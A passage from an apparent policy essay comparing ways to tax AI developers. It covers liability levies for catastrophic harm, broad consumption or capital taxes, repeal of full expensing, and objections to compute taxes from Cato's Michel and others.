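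Others want courts to make developers pay for the harm they cause. This may be enough when the developer can afford the damages. A developer worth $100 billion that has a 1-in-500 chance of causing $50 billion of damage expects to pay $100 million, which is the whole expected harm. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $200 million because it can't pay more than it has. A levy should then charge the remaining $1.8 billion, since charging the full $2 billion would make the developer pay twice for part of the harm. This assumes that victims can prove who harmed them. If they often can't, the levy should cover a larger share.

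Many economists would raise the money from a broad tax rather than a tax on AI. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of working hours over 10 to 15 years, while about two thirds of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Its options include a value-added tax, a wealth tax and lower payroll taxes for employers. In *Future tax policy*, Korinek also favours taxing consumption. He is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the analysis.

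Gordon and Patel would rather reform the taxation of capital. They cite projections in which US federal debt rises from 101% of national output to 175% by 2056, and still reaches about 126% in the most favourable AI scenario. These proposals could replace the rent tax in the assignment and might raise more revenue, but they weren't designed to change how fast developers go.

One broad reform would be to repeal the rule that lets companies deduct the full price of a machine at once. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) suggest this in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. They say the rule favours machines over workers, because an employer who pays an employee $500,000 over ten years has to spread the deduction over those years. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute,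 answers that wages are also deductible in the year the company pays them, so the rule treats both alike. In a race, repeal would act like a tax of about 4% on a profitable company's chips, as would the Senate proposals to end the deduction for data centres.

Michel thinks no special tax on AI is justified. He argues that because other companies use AI to make their own products, a tax on compute raises costs at each stage of production and becomes a hidden tax on consumers. For example, if a cloud company and then a software company each add 20% to their costs, a $10 chip tax raises the final customer's price by $14.40. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares a compute tax to taxing ladders to help people who climb trees without them, when the government could tax the coconuts instead. Michel also expects the tax to raise too little. He says even a 100% tax on a forecast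 $1.4 trillion of AI spending next year wouldn't cover the federal deficit, and much of the spending would move abroad.

The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin takes a similar view in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. He doubts that AI will displace workers too quickly for governments to cope, and he sees nothing in AI that would stop ordinary income and consumption taxes from working.

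Both are arguing about jobs and revenue, where they have a good case. Michel prefers to exempt the normal return on investment and tax anything above it at the same rate as wages, which is close to the profits tax in the assignment. He objects to taxing compute without addressing the usual exception for purchases that harm other people, and he doesn't discuss racing.
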